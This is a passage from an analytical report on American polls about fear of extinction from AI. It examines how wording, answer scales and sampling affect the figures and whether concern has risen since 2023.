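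Insincere answers may help explain why young adults were more concerned than older people in YouGov's opt-in sample in early 2023 but less worried in Monmouth's random telephone sample. They can't be the only reason, because AP-NORC's probability sample also found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over in 2026.

How much insincere answers matter depends on how common the real belief is. If 10% of respondents pick at random from five answers, three of which count towards the headline, they add 6 points to it:

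True share of 2%: 0.9 × 2% + 6% = 8%

True share of 63%: 0.9 × 63% + 6% = 63%

Random answers would quadruple the smaller figure and leave the larger one unchanged. People who answer as a joke are a bigger problem because they may all choose the most dramatic answer. If 10% of Politico's respondents had answered "almost certain" as a joke, the share of sincere respondents giving that answer would be 8% rather than 17%, while the headline share would fall only slightly, from 63% to 59%.

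### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the features by how well the evidence isolates each one's effect and how closely that evidence concerns extinction from AI, not by the size of the effect.

| Feature | Best evidence | Observed difference | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-point | The same answers, counted differently | 26 points for Politico, 35 for Quinnipiac | Not needed |
| Time horizon | The same people, asked about 10 and 50 years | 13 points | No |
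| Offering "don't know" | Experiments on other subjects | 10 to 30 points more without an opinion | Yes |
| Middle option | Experiments on other subjects | 10 to 20 points more in the middle | Yes |
| Agreeing or choosing | Pew's experiment on war and peace | 22 points | Yes |
| Answers on each side of the cut-point | Experiment on watching television | 22 points | Yes |
| Odds with examples instead of percentages | Same pool of people, two changes at once | A factor of 600,000 in the median | No |
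| Insincere answers | An opt-in sample and a probability sample | 17 points among young adults | No |
| Question order | YouGov's two April 2023 polls | None for extinction, 8 points for a pause | No |
| "Could" instead of "will" | Polls by different organisations | Unclear | No |

The evidence on time horizon comes from a question about AI and extinction, so this feature ranks above several that researchers tested by random assignment. The 13-point difference could still be partly artificial, because people who have just answered for ten years may give a higher answer for fifty simply because it seems expected.

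The experiments show that each format can change answers, but not how much it changes answers to a question about extinction. The 2018 study comparing "go extinct" with "be wiped out" used random assignment on an extinction question, but it did not mention AI and found no significant difference. The evidence is weakest for the last row. The highest figures from 2023 all come from questions that used "could", but those polls also set no deadline, and two of them asked about worry or concern.

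### Other versions of the 63%

The Politico poll offered five answers, and its 63% headline figure combines the 37% who chose one of the top two with the 26% who chose the middle one, "moderate." It therefore counts everyone who chose the middle answer as worried. Another 22% chose a lower answer.

The effect of removing "moderate" depends on where those people would have gone. In the extreme cases, all of them would have moved up and the share would have stayed at 63%, or all would have moved down and it would have been 37%. If they had split in the same ratio as everyone who took a side, the result would have been

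37% + 26% × 37 / 59 = 53%

If the people who chose the moderate answer had split evenly between the higher and lower ones, the figure would be 50%. Schuman and Presser's experiments make a figure near that plausible, but they mostly tested middle answers that favoured neither side. A moderate risk of destroying humanity is still a risk, so more of this group than usual might have chosen the higher answer.

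Removing "don't know" as well would raise the share again. If the unsure respondents had split in the same ratio as those who gave an opinion, the balanced version would have produced 37 / 59, or 63%, matching the headline figure despite the different scale. If they had leaned towards the safer answers, as responses to the questions about pace suggest, the share would have been lower.

The result of a numeric version is harder to predict. Suppose Public First had offered odds again and counted everyone who chose 1 in 10 or higher. The share would be 37% if this group were everyone who answered "significant" or "almost certain", and 63% if it also included everyone who answered "moderate". More people say they don't know when asked for odds. If that share had risen from 15% to 28%, as in Public First's 2023 poll, the range would fall to between 31% and 53%.

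Even that range is too narrow. Some people call a 3% chance of extinction significant, which would lower the bottom of the range, and showing respondents a list of rare events first could lower it much further. The result would be no easier to predict if the question asked whether destruction was "likely", because The Argument found 27% in 2026 and Yahoo found 53% a few months earlier.

Public First could test these guesses by randomly giving each quarter of its sample a different version of the question. With about 516 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be 6 points by the simple formula, which ignores weighting, or about 8 if the weights were as uneven as YouGov's. The test could detect a drop from 63% to 53%, but not one from 63% to 58%.

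## Whether concern has risen since 2023

The share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, then rose back to 45% by spring 2026. Two telephone polls suggest a much larger rise. Monmouth found 55% worried about AI threatening human existence in January 2023, and Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about this in September 2026. Probably only part of that 18-point gap is a real rise, because the wording, the pollster and the news all differed. Americans also became more negative about AI in general between 2025 and spring 2026, but people can dislike AI without fearing extinction. No poll published from October to December 2026 appears to have repeated an extinction question, so it is unclear whether September's level of concern lasted.

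### From Monmouth's 55% to Quinnipiac's 73%

The Monmouth and Quinnipiac polls are the closest match from the beginning and end of the period. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) quotes Quinnipiac's full question, which resembles Monmouth's.

| | Monmouth, January 2023 | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | How worried | How concerned |
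| Subject | Machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat" to human existence | Future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" |
| Answers | Very, somewhat, not too, not at all | Very, somewhat, not so, not at all |
| Interviews | Live, by telephone | Live, by telephone |
| Margin of error | 5.7 points | Probably 3 to 4 points |
| Headline share | 55% | 73% |

Both pollsters used the telephone, which matters because people may answer an interviewer differently from an online form. ABC News and The Washington Post moved their poll from telephone to online interviews in January 2024, and ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) warn that differences from earlier results may be due to the change. Quinnipiac used live telephone interviewers in March and May, and Quinnipiac University (2026) describes the same method for July, so it almost certainly used them in September too. Even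 so, the kind of person who answers a call from a stranger may have changed since 2023.

Chance can't explain the gap. If Quinnipiac's margin of error in September was 3.4 points, as in May, the margin on the difference is

√(5.7² + 3.4²) = 6.6 points

so random sampling alone would leave a gap of between 11 and 25 points.

Wording is a more serious problem. People can be concerned without feeling worried, and "future" and "potentially" made Quinnipiac's question easier to agree with. No experiment has measured the combined effect of these differences. If they raised Quinnipiac's figure by 11 points or more, the two polls would be compatible with no change in opinion.

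This objection applies less to the "very" answers, since weak wording should mostly attract people with mild concern. The share who were very worried or very concerned rose 13 points, from 25% to 38%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. This is the best evidence in the comparison that concern really increased.

But starting from a different poll reverses even that result, so that strong concern appears to have fallen. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute found that 43% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI threatening human existence, 5 points more than the share Quinnipiac found "very concerned" three years later. The institute's poll is a worse match for Quinnipiac's than Monmouth's is, because it used an opt-in panel and offered an extra level of concern.

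YouGov's repeated question suggests a smaller rise. Its September 2026 results for liberals and conservatives imply a total of roughly 47% to 55%, which is 1 to 9 points higher than in April 2023 and at most half of the 18-point gap between Monmouth and Quinnipiac. But YouGov first asked the question just after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. If the letter and the release of GPT-4 had already raised concern, YouGov's series misses that part of the increase, while Monmouth's January 2023 poll came before both events.

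If concern really rose by 5 to 10 points, that would roughly fit both comparisons, and wording and other differences would account for the rest of the 18-point gap. A real rise of 18 points would mean the wording had no effect, and would be hard to reconcile with YouGov's results.

### Other extinction questions asked more than once

Besides YouGov, only Reuters/Ipsos clearly repeated an extinction question in this period. The share agreeing that AI could put humankind's future at risk was about the same in May 2023 (61%) and August 2025 (58%), but the second poll took place a year before the warnings of September 2026.

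The AI Policy Institute has kept polling, but its survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, did not repeat the 2023 question about a threat to human existence. The closest item in *AI Crosstabs* (2026) is a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Of the voters surveyed, 84% agreed and 7% disagreed. They had to give a single answer to both claims, so a voter who thought the risk was small but saw no harm in Congress addressing it might also have agreed. The difference between this 84% and the institute's 76% from 2023 therefore does not show that fear of extinction rose by 8 points.

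Gallup and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center have each repeated questions about AI using probability samples, but neither series includes a question about extinction. Public First asked about extinction in 2023 and 2026, with different wording and answer options each time.

A claim that fear of extinction has risen since 2023 therefore depends mainly on YouGov's series and on comparisons between different questions. In YouGov's series, fear was no higher in spring 2026 than at the start.

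### Repeated questions about AI in general

Pollsters have repeated questions about whether AI is good or bad more often than questions about extinction. The answers can show when opinion changed, but they don't measure fear of extinction.

| Question | 2023 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley-Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% (May) | – |
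| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March) | 53% |
| Quinnipiac: employed people concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | About the same as in 2025 | 21% (April) | 30% (March) | – |
| Annenberg: AI will have a negative impact on the US | – | – | 42% (February–March) | – |

Bentley University and Gallup ask whether AI does more harm than good to society, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years before worsening in 2026. In both this series and YouGov's, concern fell by about 10 points after 2023 and had nearly returned to its starting level by spring 2026.

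Gallup's total barely changed because younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, while the share of all adults went from 40% to 39%. If young adults make up a fifth of the adult population, the share among everyone else must have fallen by 5 or 6 points. YouGov found the opposite trend among young adults on extinction, with concern falling from 60% to 43% over roughly the same period. The questions measure different things, but Gallup uses a probability sample and YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which is another reason to distrust YouGov's early figure for young adults.

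Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering more harm rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, much more than the margin of error, which is about 4.5 points after allowing for weighting in both polls. Quinnipiac also found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

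In September 2026, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. The warnings from AI researchers and executives that month evidently did not make Americans much more negative about AI in their own lives. This doesn't rule out a rise in fear of extinction, which the question doesn't cover.

Annenberg's two surveys allow a more precise test over a shorter period, because 1,241 people took part in both. The first ran from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and the second from June 16 to July 19. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%. Annenberg Public Policy Center calculated the change in two ways:

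| Method | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two full samples | −2.4 points | −7.2 to +2.4 |
| Comparing each person's two answers | −1.4 points | −5.1 to +2.3 |

The second range is narrower because comparing the same people over time removes much of the random variation in who takes part. Both ranges include zero, so the surveys show no clear change. The narrower range rules out a rise of more than about 2 points, at least among people who stayed in the panel.

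Roser points to a longer trend from the Pew Research Center. In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one in November 2021, but part or all of the change may have come before 2023. The wording also changed. In 2021 Pew defined AI for respondents and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", giving the recognition of speech and pictures as examples. Recognising pictures sounds less alarming than much of what people associated with AI in 2026.

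### Why disliking AI is not fearing extinction

People can dislike AI for many reasons without believing it will kill anyone. Annenberg asked about AI's effects on 13 areas of life, such as jobs, education and the environment, but extinction was not one of them. Respondents were most negative about personal privacy, where 69% expected a negative effect, and children's safety online (61%). In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of people who opposed a data centre in their community gave electricity costs as a reason.

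People can also fear extinction while expecting AI to be useful in the meantime. A programmer might find AI very helpful at work and still worry that a later system will escape human control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, while 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so at least 20% were concerned about survival without expecting more harm than good.

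The two attitudes are also common among different groups. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. But in April 2023, YouGov found that frequent users of AI were much more likely to be concerned about extinction than people who never used it.

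YouGov found that 70% of frequent AI users were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, almost the same as the 69% of people who never used AI, so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything. Age could explain part of the difference on AI, because young adults in that poll were unusually concerned about extinction and were probably more likely to use AI. The results are also three years apart, and many more people used AI by 2026. But they show that a group can be more negative about AI than average and less afraid of extinction.

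Even general attitudes can change independently of each other. In the four months between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while expectations about AI's impact on the country hardly changed. Neither question is therefore a safe substitute for one about extinction.

### What could explain a rise

There are at least four possible explanations for higher concern in September 2026, and more than one could be true. They make different predictions.

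| Explanation | Before September 2026 | After September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A short-lived reaction to the news | No rise | Concern falls back |
| A lasting shift | Concern is already rising | Concern stays high |
| A change among liberals only | Concern rises among liberals but not conservatives | The same |
| More people holding an opinion | Fewer people are unsure, and more are on each side | The same |

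News of the September warnings can't explain the whole rise, because concern in YouGov's polls had already grown by spring 2026, but it could explain some or all of any later increase. In YouGov's September results, 44% of conservatives were concerned, no more than in 2023, which is evidence against a general panic. President Trump's dismissal of the warnings may have reassured some conservatives.

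The evidence for a lasting rise in concern is strongest for the period since 2025. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, concern about extinction rose 8 points in YouGov's polls, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose 8 points in Gallup's, and the share expecting more harm in daily life rose 11 points in Quinnipiac's. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, Gallup a probability-based panel and Quinnipiac random telephone calls, so a flaw in one sampling method is unlikely to have caused all three increases. Quinnipiac's result then held steady for six months.

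The evidence that concern has risen over the whole period since 2023 is weaker, because concern in YouGov's and Gallup's polls only rose back to about where it started.

A change among liberals fits YouGov's figures for 2023 and September 2026, but it can't explain the whole gap between Monmouth and Quinnipiac. Suppose liberals are 30% of adults and were as worried as everyone else in January 2023, at 55%. Even if every liberal had become concerned by September 2026, the total would have risen by only

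0.30 × 45 = 13.5 points

The smaller rise that YouGov found among liberals would add about 6 points, which is enough to support a modest real increase in concern but not an 18-point one.

This explanation fits the months in between less well. YouGov found that concern among Republicans rose almost as much as among Democrats between March 2025 and spring 2026. Republicans also cooled towards AI in general. Gallup found that the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, a larger drop than in any other political group. A partisan gap on extinction may have opened later, or it may depend on how the question is worded. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. When YouGov named AI a month later, the gap was only 4 points.

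A growing number of people with an opinion explains part of the change in Quinnipiac's question about daily life. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% between April 2025 and March 2026. In the earlier poll, reported in a Quinnipiac University Poll release, 54% of people with an opinion expected more harm than good. If that proportion had stayed the same while more people formed an opinion, the share expecting more harm would have been

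0.89 × 54% = 48%

That accounts for 4 of the 11 points. The other 7 must have come from a change in the balance of opinion, and the share expecting more good than harm did fall, from 38% to 34%.

This explanation does not fit the polling on extinction. Almost nobody answered "don't know" in Monmouth's 2023 poll, so there was no large undecided group that could have become concerned by 2026. In YouGov's series, the shares who were unsure and concerned both grew.

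Learning about AI could also make people more concerned, even if they already had an opinion. In late 2024, according to Nanji, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. But polls don't consistently show that Americans think they know more about AI than before. In Gallup's polls, the share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's, the share who said they knew a good amount or a great deal went from 47% in April 2025 to 45% in March 2026. Even if the knowledgeable share grew by 6 points, and those people became as concerned as the people who said they knew a great deal in 2024, total concern would have risen by only about a point.

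### Polls since September 2026

From October 9 to 13, 2026, a month after the warnings, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults from a probability-based panel. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) quotes ABC's main result, that 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Roser adds that 17% called it "extremely bad" and 2% called it "extremely good".

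The 57% is not evidence of a sharp rise from Gallup's 39% in May, because the questions are not comparable. Gallup offered a middle answer, which 52% chose, while the Ipsos figures leave almost no room for one. The October result shows that opinion of AI was still negative on balance, but not whether fear of extinction had faded.

Roser's review, published on November 16, still relied on Quinnipiac's September poll for evidence about the most extreme risks. He writes that 73% "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but Quinnipiac asked about concern, not belief. His other evidence is about AI in general, so it doesn't help show whether the change in fear of extinction was a brief reaction or a lasting one.

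A few months may also be too short to tell whether a shift in concern will last. After the first wave of publicity in spring 2023, concern in YouGov's polls fell by only 3 points in seven months, then by another 7 over the following year. If concern fades at the same pace this time, it would still be close to September's level in December 2026, and a poll taken then could not be used to distinguish a lasting shift from a slow return to normal.

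The simplest test would be for Quinnipiac to repeat its question about human survival. With two samples of about the size it normally uses, the margin of error on the change would be

√(3.4² + 3.4²) = 4.8 points

Concern would therefore have to fall from 73% to about 68% before chance became an unlikely explanation for the drop. A larger drop during a quieter period for AI news would suggest that September's figure was partly a reaction to events. If concern was still near 73% in late 2027, that level of concern would be much harder to attribute to one month's news.
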